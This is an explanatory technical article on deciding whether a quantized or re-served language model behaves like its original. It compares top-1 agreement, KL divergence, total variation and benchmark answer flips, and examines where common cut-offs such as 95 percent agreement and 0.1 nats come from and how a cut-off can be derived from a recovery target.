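# Thresholds for judging whether a replacement language model behaves like the original

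## How a replacement model is compared with the original

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of stored numbers, called weights, and on the software and hardware that do arithmetic on them. People who run a model often replace it with a version that costs less to run and should behave the same way, such as a compressed copy or the same weights on faster software. The replacement nearly always changes the predictions slightly, so someone has to decide whether it is close enough to the original.

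Many people use rules of thumb to judge whether a *replacement* model behaves like the original, or *reference model*. Under one rule, the replacement passes if the two models agree on the most likely next word in at least 95 percent of comparisons. Under another, it passes if a statistic called KL divergence is 0.1 or less. Fixed values like these are called *cut-offs*. People disagree about whether a replacement that meets such a cut-off behaves like the reference model, partly because they disagree about what "behave like" should mean.

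### A quantized copy, and other kinds of replacement

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an open model, so anyone may download its weights. At 16 bits each, its roughly 35 billion weights fill some 70 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4* is a copy in a 4-bit number format. kyaky's page for a rival copy, also named *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4*, lists the size of Red Hat AI's copy as 24.0 gigabytes.

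Red Hat AI ran the copy and the original on the same benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The copy scored 96.08 on school mathematics problems, compared with the original's 95.73, and 74.67 on programming tasks, compared with 77.33. The *recovery*, which is the copy's score divided by the original's, was 100.4 percent for mathematics and 96.6 percent for programming. Qwen, the model's developer, offers its own 8-bit copy and describes its performance as "nearly identical" to the original's, but that phrase doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

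There are far more copies to choose from than these two. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of quantized copies of this one model, from many publishers with different recipes. According to the paper, running a full set of benchmarks on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so practitioners instead use less demanding statistics that compare the copy's predictions with the original's.

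A replacement can come from quantization, but also from keeping the same weights and changing the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Computers round the result of every addition, so the same numbers summed in a different order can give slightly different totals, and different programs sum in different orders. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one set of weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in nine configurations on 500 questions. Processing 50 questions together instead of one at a time changed the model's most likely first token on 5 of the 500. New hardware can have a similar effect.

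A customer who moves to another provider's deployment of an open model may get new software, new hardware and a new quantization at once, without seeing any of these changes. A new release goes further because the developer has changed the weights on purpose, and it may come unannounced. One user reports in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B — NVFP4 (validated frozen snapshot)*, a backup that user keeps, that the publisher of another 4-bit Qwen copy replaced its files under the same name on 10 July 2026, and that the model then began repeating phrases.

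Researchers can also replace a single component of a model with an approximation. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench left the weights unchanged and compressed only the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the text it has read so far. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) tried simpler versions of each block of weights in small models, one block at a time. At every step, the method kept a swap only if the compressed file shrank and the KL divergence stayed under a set limit.

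### Next-token distributions and teacher forcing

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score z(v) for every token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum over all tokens u

The resulting list of probabilities is the *next-token distribution*. T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets; a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. To write an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five.

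*Teacher forcing* compares two models on the same text, chosen in advance. At each position, both models give their distributions for the next token, and the text then supplies that token regardless of what either model would have picked. If the models wrote their own answers instead, they would be continuing different texts once they picked different tokens, and any later gap in their predictions might come from the models or only from the texts.

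The text can come from the reference model itself. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, has the 16-bit original write complete answers to a range of prompts, then forces the quantized model to follow the same tokens. Others, such as localbench in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, use existing text. localbench takes about 250,000 tokens of chats, code, long documents and other material, and compares the models on these prompts without generating any text.

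Teacher forcing returns the replacement to the reference text after every disagreement, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. The rate of agreement per token can therefore be much higher than the share of answers that match in full. If the models disagreed at 5 percent of positions, and each disagreement were independent of the others, only 0.6 percent of their 100-token greedy answers would be identical (0.95 to the power of 100). Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that disagreements cluster, which should make identical answers more common than that, though still far below 95 percent.

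### Top-1 agreement, KL divergence and total variation

Write p for the reference model's distribution at some position and q for the replacement's.

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which p and q rank the same token first. The *token flip rate* is one minus this share.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

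KL is measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. The order of p and q matters. Here the reference model comes first, so its probabilities are the weights, and KL is large where the reference model gives a token a high probability and the replacement gives it a probability near zero. KL is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

*Total variation* adds up the absolute differences and halves them:

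TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any token or set of tokens. Published comparisons normally report KL divergence and total variation as averages over all positions.

Two invented cases show how far these measurements can come apart. In both, only three tokens have any probability.

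| Text so far | Token | Reference model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | Sydney | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| | Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "They painted the door" | blue | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| | green | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| | red | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the capital, both models rank Canberra first, so they agree. The other two measurements are

KL = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085 nats

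TV = ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20

(With the models in the opposite order, KL would be 0.092.) For the door, the favourite changes from blue to green, so the models disagree, and yet

KL = 0.46 ln(0.46/0.44) + 0.44 ln(0.44/0.46) + 0 ≈ 0.0009 nats

TV = ½ (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) = 0.02

The KL divergence is almost a hundred times smaller in the door example than in the capital example, but the top token changes only in the door example. Which difference is worse depends on how tokens are chosen. Under greedy decoding, both models output "Canberra", but the replacement outputs "green" for the door where the original outputs "blue". When tokens are sampled, the replacement outputs "Canberra" half the time instead of 70 percent of the time, and a user would need a great many samples to notice any difference in the door's color.

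Felicio proves that the top token can change only if total variation is at least half the reference model's lead, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. A flip therefore needs a total variation of at least 0.25 for Canberra, where the lead is 0.50, but only 0.01 for the near-tie between blue and green. Wu and Xu measured flips when they moved a model from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, with or without changing the serving software. Every flip was among the 39 of their 500 questions where the two highest scores, before conversion to probabilities, were within 0.25 of each other. The number of flips at a given KL varies with the model and the text.

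The llama.cpp documentation page *Perplexity* gives a sense of scale with measured values for replacements of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. llama.cpp is a popular program for running quantized models.

| Replacement | Text | Top-1 agreement | KL, nats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, quantized from 14.97 to 7.96 GiB | Wikipedia articles | 97.7% | 0.0014 | llama.cpp |
| Llama 3 8B, quantized from 14.97 to 4.58 GiB | Wikipedia articles | 91.9% | 0.031 | llama.cpp |
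| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other serving software and 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic | First token of 500 answers | 98.6% | 0.0006 | Wu and Xu |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one component (attention) computed by a different routine in 16-bit arithmetic | First token of 500 answers | 92.0% | 0.081 | Wu and Xu |
| SmolLM2-135M, blocks of weights swapped for approximations | 8,192 tokens from Wikipedia | 97.3% | 0.0019 | Koike-Akino |

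The smaller Llama copy and the Qwen model with the different attention routine both miss a cut-off of 95 percent agreement but easily meet a cut-off of 0.1 nats. So whether a replacement passes may well depend on which of these two rules of thumb someone uses.

### What 0.1 nats guarantees

KL divergence is hard to picture, but a standard result, *Pinsker's inequality*, turns it into a limit on total variation:

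TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL divergence at some position is 0.1 nats, the total variation there is at most √0.05, or about 0.22, so no token's probability has moved by more than that. This limit is sometimes close to the true value. In the capital of Australia example, the limit is 0.206 and the total variation is 0.20.

Combined with Felicio's result about leads, this means that at 0.1 nats the top token can change only where the reference model's lead is below about 0.45. The top token therefore can't change where the model is confident, but it can change across a wide range of smaller leads.

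Koike-Akino notes that the inequality also holds for averages, so average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL. An average KL of 0.1 nats therefore limits average total variation to about 0.22, but individual positions can diverge much more. For example, the average is also 0.1 nats if 99 positions have no divergence and one has 10 nats. The inequality also does not show that the two models will write the same text, because it covers only one prediction step at a time.

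*Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) measures KL in bits rather than nats, so its version of the inequality has a different constant. A KL of 0.1 bits is only 0.069 nats and limits total variation to 0.19.

### Three questions behind a cut-off

People use a threshold to decide at least three different things: whether anything has changed, whether it has changed enough to matter, and whether it has changed for the worse.

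Whether anything has changed is harder to determine than it sounds, because even an unchanged model can vary from run to run. For KL or total variation, the answer is yes whenever the true value is above zero, as it is in both the capital and the door examples. The answer is most useful to people who need exact agreement, such as a developer whose tests compare new outputs with stored ones.

How much change matters depends on how the model is used. A 20-point shift in the probability of "Canberra" doesn't affect a user who always takes the most likely answer, provided that answer is still "Canberra", but it matters a lot to someone who samples thousands of answers. There is no formula for deciding how much change is acceptable. Wu and Xu propose that operators write down a limit for each kind of request in advance, along with what they will do if the replacement exceeds it.

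None of the three measurements can show whether a change is for the worse, because all of them use the reference model as the standard. If the labels in the first example were exchanged, so that the reference model gave 0.70 to Sydney and the replacement gave it 0.50, the replacement would have moved away from a mistake, but KL would still be 0.085.

Nikolić and colleagues make the same separation for benchmark answers. They count the questions that only the replacement gets right and those that only the reference model gets right. Both kinds are *answer flips*. The total number of flips is the volume of change, and the balance between the two kinds is its direction. If 60 of 1,000 answers flip, 30 in each direction, the score does not change. If 40 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the score drops by 2 percentage points, although the volume is the same.

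Felicio reports that two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, produced the same KL on mathematics problems (0.10 nats) and nearly the same token flip rate. But accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

Next-token predictions can indicate whether a replacement is better or worse than the original if they are compared with the token that actually comes next in the text. The llama.cpp documentation recommends looking at how much quantization changes the probability of that token at each position. Rises and falls of similar size suggest that quantization has only added noise, while larger falls suggest a worse model. For the 4.58 GiB copy of Llama 3 8B, the probability fell by at least 19.6 percentage points at the worst 1 percent of positions and rose by at least 12.1 at the best 1 percent, so the copy is somewhat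 worse on this test.

The five main approaches to judging a replacement model address different questions. A significance test checks whether anything has changed. Three approaches set how much change is too much: a fixed cut-off on next-token predictions, a cut-off derived from a stated target, and a cut-off based on the ordinary variation of a hosted model. The fifth addresses change for the worse by setting a *margin*, the largest loss of task performance that users have agreed in advance to accept.

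## The case for a fixed cut-off on next-token predictions

A fixed cut-off is the simplest of the five approaches. There are good reasons to compare two models' next-token predictions, but there is much less support for any particular cut-off, such as 95 percent agreement or 0.1 nats.

### Why compare predictions instead of scores

A benchmark needs questions with known answers, and for mathematics or programming the model has to write a full solution to each. Comparing predictions works on any text, because the reference model's predictions are the standard. If the text already exists, neither model has to write anything, so the test is quick. Kawrakow, the programmer who added KL divergence to llama.cpp, recalls that running a model with 7 billion weights over a standard set of Wikipedia articles once took 70 minutes on an ordinary processor. On a graphics card it now takes less than a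 minute.

Comparing next-token predictions also yields more data for the same effort, since every position in the text provides a data point. For the 4.58 GiB copy of Llama 3 8B, the llama.cpp documentation lists a standard error of 0.07 percentage points for top-1 agreement, which implies about 144,000 positions. A benchmark score of 75 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Neighbouring positions in a text aren't independent, so 0.07 is probably too small, but the difference in precision is still large.

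Benchmarks also mark each answer as simply right or wrong. Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* gives the example of a model that assigns 0.51 to the right answer and 0.49 to a wrong one. If quantization swaps the two numbers, the model loses all credit for the question, although its probabilities have hardly changed. The company saw the effect of such near-ties when it quantized Llama 3.1 8B in four increasingly aggressive steps. After the second step, the model scored 67.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.6 percent for the original, but KL divergence on the prompts had more than doubled since the first step. Fireworks AI therefore advises against drawing conclusions from small differences in benchmark scores, especially those below 1 percent.

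### Answer flips behind a nearly unchanged score

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research, makes the best-known argument for measuring divergence. It argues that equal accuracy isn't enough because people usually want a compressed model as a "drop-in replacement" for the original, and it proposes measuring KL divergence and answer flips as well.

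They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept the rest of the calculation in 16 bits, produced few flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the totals by another 20 to 40 percent.

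Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. This is because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those answers more often. On MMLU, the best option's average lead over the second-best was 0.76 where Llama 2 70B was right and 0.43 where it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

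Suppose a model with those rates had 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. It would lose 30 of its right answers and change 53 of its wrong ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers landed on the correct option, it would gain 18. The score would drop from 60.0 to 58.8 percent, while 4.8 percent of all answers would switch between right and wrong. According to the paper, changed answers land on the correct option more than a third of the time, which brings the score closer to the original.

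Random noise has the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues added a little noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49.4 to 49.0 percent, but 8.2 percent of the answers flipped.

The paper makes a similar case against *perplexity*, the traditional measure of how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that come next in the text, so lower is better. If quantization raises some of these probabilities and lowers others, the changes can cancel in the average. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so differences at separate positions can't cancel.

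To check whether their two measures agree, the authors calculated KL over the tokens of the answer options and compared it with the share of flips. On MMLU, the rank correlation across models and quantization schemes was 0.981, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the copies identically. This is strong evidence that KL can rank copies by how much their answers change, but it doesn't show how much KL is too much. Both measures also came from the same questions, so KL on Wikipedia articles might not rank the copies equally well.

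It is less certain that users would notice the flips. The authors gave the models 80 two-turn conversations from the MT-Bench test and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Copies with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower grades (a rank correlation of −0.75), a pattern the authors associate with the larger models. Grades correlated less strongly with MMLU accuracy, at 0.36. Under the 4-bit scheme, Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to 7.02, but Llama 2 13B rose from 6.52 to 6.81. The authors attribute such gains to errors in GPT-4's grading. If they are right, errors of that size could also explain much of the larger model's loss.

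The authors also read the replies and found that the 4-bit copy of the 70B model ignored more instructions and made more mistakes. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective, and that flips are only a warning sign and may not lead to worse results on a given task.

The paper calls an accuracy difference of at most 2 percent "negligible" and says that flips of 5 percent or more can be "significant". It uses these numbers to describe its results, and doesn't derive either one or propose it as a cut-off. It also treats greedy decoding as fully repeatable, so the 5 percent figure doesn't account for flips between runs of an unchanged model, which a significance test would have to include.

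Others had made parts of this argument before. Felicio traces it to Xu and colleagues, who in 2021 measured how often compressed versions of BERT, an older language model, kept the original's labels and how far their probabilities moved from the original's. *Divergent Token Metrics*, also from 2024, argues that accuracy and perplexity fail to reflect the quality of generated text. But Fireworks AI cites Dutta and colleagues, and so does Unsloth, a publisher of quantized models that calls KL divergence "one of the gold standards" for reporting quantization errors.

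### How the measurement works in llama.cpp

Many publishers of quantized models measure divergence with llama.cpp's perplexity tool. The procedure takes two runs:

1. The user chooses a text. By convention, llama.cpp contributors use the test portion of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. The user runs the 16-bit model on the text with the option `--kl-divergence-base` and a file name. The program saves the model's score for every token in the vocabulary at each position it evaluates. For Llama 3 this file takes up 37 GiB, but one file serves for any number of copies.
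3. The user runs a quantized copy on the same text, with the same file and the extra option `--kl-divergence`. The program compares the two models' predictions position by position.
4. The program prints the mean KL divergence with its uncertainty, the perplexity of both models, and "same top p", its name for top-1 agreement. It also prints percentiles, which show how much the probability of the actual next token changed at the worst and best positions.

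The documentation includes results for dozens of copies of Llama 3 8B. The table below adds three copies to the two shown earlier and includes more of the program's output. The perplexity column gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the copy's perplexity to the original's. In the worst 1 percent of positions, the probability of the actual next token fell by at least the amount in the last column.

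| Format | Size, GiB | Mean KL, nats | Same top p | Log perplexity ratio | Fall at worst 1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 7.96 | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 0.0004 | 3.7 points |
| q6_K | 6.14 | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 0.0035 | 6.8 points |
| q4_K_M | 4.58 | 0.031 | 91.9% | 0.028 | 19.6 points |
| q3_K_M | 3.74 | 0.102 | not given | 0.100 | not given |
| q2_K | 2.96 | 0.445 | 71.1% | 0.448 | 87.2 points |

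The two popular cut-offs, which give different results for the 4.58 GiB copy, are far apart on this scale. The 6.14 GiB copy only just passes the 95 percent agreement cut-off, while even a 4.03 GiB copy, with a KL of 0.087, passes the 0.1 nat cut-off. Someone who switched from the first cut-off to the second could therefore move from a 6-bit copy to a 3-bit one on the same evidence.

Kawrakow now thinks KL divergence is hardly worth the trouble. He sees its advantage as a mean that is much less uncertain than perplexity on the same amount of text. But perplexity runs have become so fast that he would rather avoid the huge file that KL divergence requires. In one set of quantized copies, he found a correlation of 0.988 between mean KL divergence and the logarithm of perplexity.

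He reasons that both measures average the same quantity, ln(p/q). The log perplexity ratio averages it over the tokens in the text, while KL averages it over all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If tokens appeared in the text as often as the reference model predicts, the two averages would be equal in the long run.

The table partly supports him. For the two smallest copies, KL and the log perplexity ratio are almost the same. For the 6.14 GiB copy, KL is more than 1.5 times the log perplexity ratio, as one would expect if some rises and falls in probability had cancelled out in the ratio. KL therefore adds little information about badly damaged copies and is more useful for comparing copies that are all close to the original.

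### Where 95 percent and 0.1 nats come from

The llama.cpp documentation does not recommend either number as a pass mark, or set any other cut-off. The most explicit limits come from Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide for developers checking that a model gives the same predictions on Modular's serving software as on the software it came from. The table lists what several widely used sources propose.

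| Source | Stated limit | Text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Maximum KL of 0.01 nats | Tokens generated after short prompts | None |
| Fireworks AI | KL below 0.007 nats | Prompts and the original's answers | Experience with deployed models |
| Dutta and colleagues | None (5 percent flips counts as "significant") | Benchmark questions | Describes their results |
| llama.cpp | None | Wikipedia articles | – |
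| localbench | None | Chats, code, long documents and other material | – |
| Unsloth | None | Wikipedia articles, code, and prompts from several benchmarks | – |

None of these sources derives or recommends either 95 percent or 0.1 nats. At least one informal scale for Qwen models classes a mean KL above 0.1 nats as substantial, but its author offers the scale as an aid to ranking copies and gives no derivation. Both numbers may have become common simply because they are round.

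The limits with an identifiable author are much stricter than 0.1 nats, and they don't transfer easily to other tests. Modular's limit applies to the largest KL at any position, which tends to grow as the test gets longer. Its example script checks only 15 positions, five generated tokens for each of three prompts. When llama.cpp's developers compared Llama 3 8B in two different 16-bit number formats on Wikipedia articles, the mean KL was only 0.000025 nats, but the maximum was 0.0122. That maximum exceeds Modular's limit, so the model would have failed even though almost anyone would consider it unchanged. Modular tells users to decide what counts as significant for their own purposes.

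Fireworks AI is equally cautious about its figure of 0.007 nats. The company writes that it is hard to define a single acceptable value for divergence, and that KL below this level generally goes with "high-quality deployments". It doesn't say how it judged quality. In its own test of Llama 3.1 8B, the third step of quantization had a KL of 0.0060 on the prompts and 0.0077 on the generated answers, so the copy would meet the limit on the prompts but exceed it on the answers.

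Publishers of small copies often ignore such limits. The post *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)* compares eleven heavily compressed copies of a large model from Meta. Their mean KL ranges from 0.16 to 0.93 nats and their top-1 agreement from 63 to 84 percent, so all of them would fail both popular cut-offs. The author still picks two as the best choices below 50 gigabytes, and uses KL only to compare copies of similar size. The author adds that a copy closer to the original isn't strictly better, "just more similar". Quesma, which plotted KL against file size for copies of a Qwen model, also says that such a chart doesn't show whether the difference matters.

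### A screen for damaged models

In the most defensible version of this view, a large divergence is a sign that something is badly wrong, and evaluators use the test to eliminate damaged models before spending time on benchmarks. An approximate cut-off is enough for this purpose.

A fixed cut-off easily catches badly damaged copies. The smallest copies of Llama 3 8B in the llama.cpp results, at 1.88 GiB, have a KL above 2.2 nats and a perplexity of around 60, compared with 6.2 for the original. They would fail whether the cut-off was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 nat. As an example of such damage in use, Unsloth reports that its most compressed copies of Qwen3.8-27B repeat themselves, return empty replies, and fail when they have to call external tools.

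This kind of screen can also detect software mistakes. Modular suggests looking at the average KL together with the maximum. If only the maximum is high, the problem may be limited to a single position, but if both are high, the new software probably differs systematically from the old. A developer can learn this from a few prompts without knowing the right answer to any of them.

The screen is much less informative about models that pass, and even seemingly good top-1 agreement can be misleading. Unsloth now considers top-1 agreement a poor guide to actual use because it covers only one prediction at a time. The company had the original and its copies each continue 300 prompts for 32 tokens with greedy decoding. One copy with 77 percent top-1 agreement scored only about 8 percent on this longer test. Unsloth recommends such copies for short factual questions at most.

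On this version of the view, a model that fails the screen needs further investigation, and one that passes is then tested on the work it will do. Fireworks AI, which makes one of the strongest cases for measuring divergence, also runs benchmarks as a check and leaves the final judgement on quality to the developers who use its models.

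## The case for deriving the cut-off from a stated target

With a fixed cut-off, such as 0.1 nats, the evaluator has to guess what a passing copy has preserved. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) instead have users state what the copy must preserve, and then derive the cut-off from measurements on that particular model.

The authors want to avoid "arbitrary KL thresholds", and they also consider it arbitrary to compress every model to 4 bits. The same number of bits affects models differently. In *SHq*, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) stored five models at 4 bits with one method, and KL divergence ranged from 0.009 nats for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to 0.020 nats for Llama 3.1 8B.

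### Task-lossless and distribution-lossless copies

Most people who run open models sample the answers, so even the original's benchmark scores vary by about 1 percent from run to run. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh argue that a copy whose scores stay within this variation is lossless for practical purposes, and they set two targets based on this idea.

A copy is *task-lossless* if its recovery, averaged over seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, is at least 99 percent. It is *distribution-lossless* if its *expected acceptance rate* (EAR) is at least 0.99. At each position, this rate is the probability that the two models' distributions share:

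EAR = Σ min( p(v), q(v) ) = 1 − TV(p, q)

The published figure is the average over all positions. In the capital of Australia example, the shared probability is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80, which is one minus the total variation of 0.20.

The name comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large model accepts or rejects. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the large model accepts a proposal with exactly this probability.

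According to the paper, an EAR of 0.99 means the original and the copy produce the same token 99 percent of the time "under optimal coupling". In optimal coupling, both models draw their tokens from shared randomness, arranged so that they agree as often as possible. Ordinary users don't sample this way. If two identical models completed the sentence about Australia independently, they would name the same city only 54 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), although their EAR is 1. EAR also differs from top-1 agreement. In the door example, EAR is 0.98 even though the top token changes.

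EAR is easier to interpret than KL, but the 0.99 cut-off is a round number, like 95 percent. If EAR is 0.99 at every position, even two coupled models would produce identical 100-token answers only 37 percent of the time. The authors also accept 0.985 for some models. The distribution-lossless target is therefore another fixed cut-off on next-token predictions. Only the task-lossless target leads to a cut-off calculated for each model.

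### What each target costs in bits

The paper's quantization method, SLQ, can store each layer of a model at a different precision, from 2 to 8 bits. It estimates how much the predictions change when each group of layers loses precision, then looks for the smallest copy that meets the target. The table shows the average bits per weight and the recovery of the resulting copies. The last column shows copies at about 4 bits throughout.

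| Model | Task-lossless: bits | Recovery | Distribution-lossless: bits | Recovery | Recovery at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.73 | 99.8% | 5.75 | 100.1% | not given |

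(For Qwen3.5-27B, the bit counts leave out some layers that stay at 16 bits.)

All five task-lossless copies reached 99 percent, four of them with fewer than 4 bits per weight. This supports the method, because the search predicted from KL alone that these copies would pass. But the test isn't very demanding, since the plain 4-bit copies of three models passed too.

The recovery figures are also noisy. The 4.72-bit copy of Qwen3-8B scored a full percentage point higher than the 5.70-bit copy, although the larger copy should be closer to the original. The noise is therefore about as large as the loss the target allows.

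Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, objects that the paper neither tests whether the loss is within a stated margin nor calculates how many questions that would take. Singh estimates that it typically takes 1,184 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, to establish that two equally good models are within 2 percentage points of each other. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 4,700. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh used 1,319. Averaging seven benchmarks over three runs reduces the error, but the reversal between the two Qwen3-8B copies suggests that about half a point could easily remain.

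The distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B is very close to the original by every other measurement. Its KL is 0.0023 nats, about a fortieth of the popular cut-off. The authors had the original answer 15 prompts with greedy decoding, then used teacher forcing to compare the copy's predictions. The models agreed on the top token at 98.1 percent of 6,531 positions, ranging from 96.1 percent for an explanation of mRNA vaccines to 99.6 percent for a cookie recipe. The authors describe the 124 disagreements as stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation. Because the disagreements are spread evenly through the answers, they also conclude that errors don't build up over longer texts, but teacher forcing can't show this because it gives the copy the original's preceding tokens at every position.

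The task-lossless copy writes slightly more reasoning than the original, which its accuracy score doesn't measure. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so longer reasoning takes more time and computation. On the GSM8K problems, with three runs of each, the original and the distribution-lossless copy both wrote an average of 2,051 tokens of reasoning. The task-lossless copy wrote 2,097, or 2.2 percent more, and the plain 4-bit copy wrote 2.9 percent more than the original. The task-lossless copy's accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher than the original's (94.7 percent compared with 94.1).

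The task-lossless copy wrote 50 more tokens on average than the original even on the 1,195 problems that both models solved in all three runs, so longer attempts at problems it got wrong don't explain the extra reasoning. The difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between runs of the same problem, about 19 percent, but with this many problems it is very unlikely to be chance. An accuracy target doesn't limit running costs, so users who care about those costs need to include them in the target.

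### Single-point calibration

To find the cut-off for a task-lossless copy, the authors assume that recovery falls in a straight line as KL rises:

recovery ≈ 1 − α · KL

The slope α shows how sensitive a model's scores are to divergence. At a KL of zero, recovery is 1, so one more point is enough to fix the line. The authors call this *single-point calibration*:

1. Quantize the model far enough that its benchmark scores clearly fall, for example to 4 bits.
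2. Measure this copy's KL and its recovery.
3. Calculate the slope: α = (1 − recovery) / KL.
4. Calculate the cut-off: KL cut-off = (1 − target recovery) / α.

SLQ then searches for the smallest copy below the cut-off. Building and testing every candidate would take too long, so it predicts each candidate's KL from the estimates for its layers. These predictions can be systematically too high or too low, so SLQ scales them by the ratio of measured to predicted KL at the calibration point. Apart from the layer estimates, the procedure needs only one measurement of KL and two benchmark runs, one for the original and one for the calibration copy.

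A badly chosen calibration point would give a bad cut-off, so the authors add a check. When the search ends, they measure the chosen copy's KL and divide it by the predicted KL. If this ratio differs from the ratio at the calibration point by more than a factor of two, they reject the copy and calibrate again at a different point. They also advise against calibrating at 3 bits and report that 4-bit and 6-bit points give similar slopes.

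The check only catches errors in the predicted KL. If that prediction is right but α is wrong, the copy passes the check and may still lose more than 1 percent. Only another benchmark run on the final copy would detect that loss.

### A worked example

The paper doesn't list the slopes it used, but it gives the KL and recovery of copies made with two other quantization methods, QTIP and YAQA. Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) designed YAQA to keep the KL of the whole model's output low (*Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*). Any of these copies could serve as a calibration point.

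The slopes and cut-offs in the table below are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the paper. The last column shows how the cut-off would change if the true recovery were half a percentage point lower or higher.

| Copy | KL, nats | Recovery | α | KL cut-off for 99% recovery | Cut-off with a half-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.0172 | 97.94% | 1.20 | 0.008 | 0.007 to 0.011 |
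| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP, 3 bits | 0.0510 | 96.00% | 0.78 | 0.013 | 0.011 to 0.015 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, QTIP, 4 bits | 0.0244 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 to no limit |
| Llama-3.3-70B, YAQA, 4 bits | 0.0150 | 99.5% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.015 to no limit |

For the first row, the loss is 1 − 0.9794 = 0.0206, so α = 0.0206 / 0.0172 ≈ 1.20, and the cut-off is 0.01 / 1.20 ≈ 0.008 nats. The popular cut-off of 0.1 nats would be twelve times too loose for this model.

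The two estimates for Llama-3.3-70B differ by a factor of eight, although both are for the same target. A cut-off of 0.1 nats would be too strict by one estimate and too loose by the other. The copy with the higher KL also has the better recovery, which is the opposite of what the equation predicts.

This instability comes from dividing by a loss that is too small to measure. A recovery of 99.9 percent could have been rounded from anything between 99.85 and 99.95, and rounding alone can move the cut-off from 0.16 to 0.49 nats. If the calibration copy scores above the original, as the task-lossless Qwen3-8B did, α is negative and there is no cut-off.

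The figures still suggest that models need different cut-offs. The 4-bit copy of the 8B model and the YAQA copy of the 70B model have similar KL, but the smaller model lost about four times as much of its score. Even with a half-point error in the unfavourable direction, the 70B model's cut-off would be 0.015 nats, above the range for the 8B model's 4-bit copy. The larger model probably tolerates more divergence, but these figures don't show whether it tolerates twice or thirty times as much.

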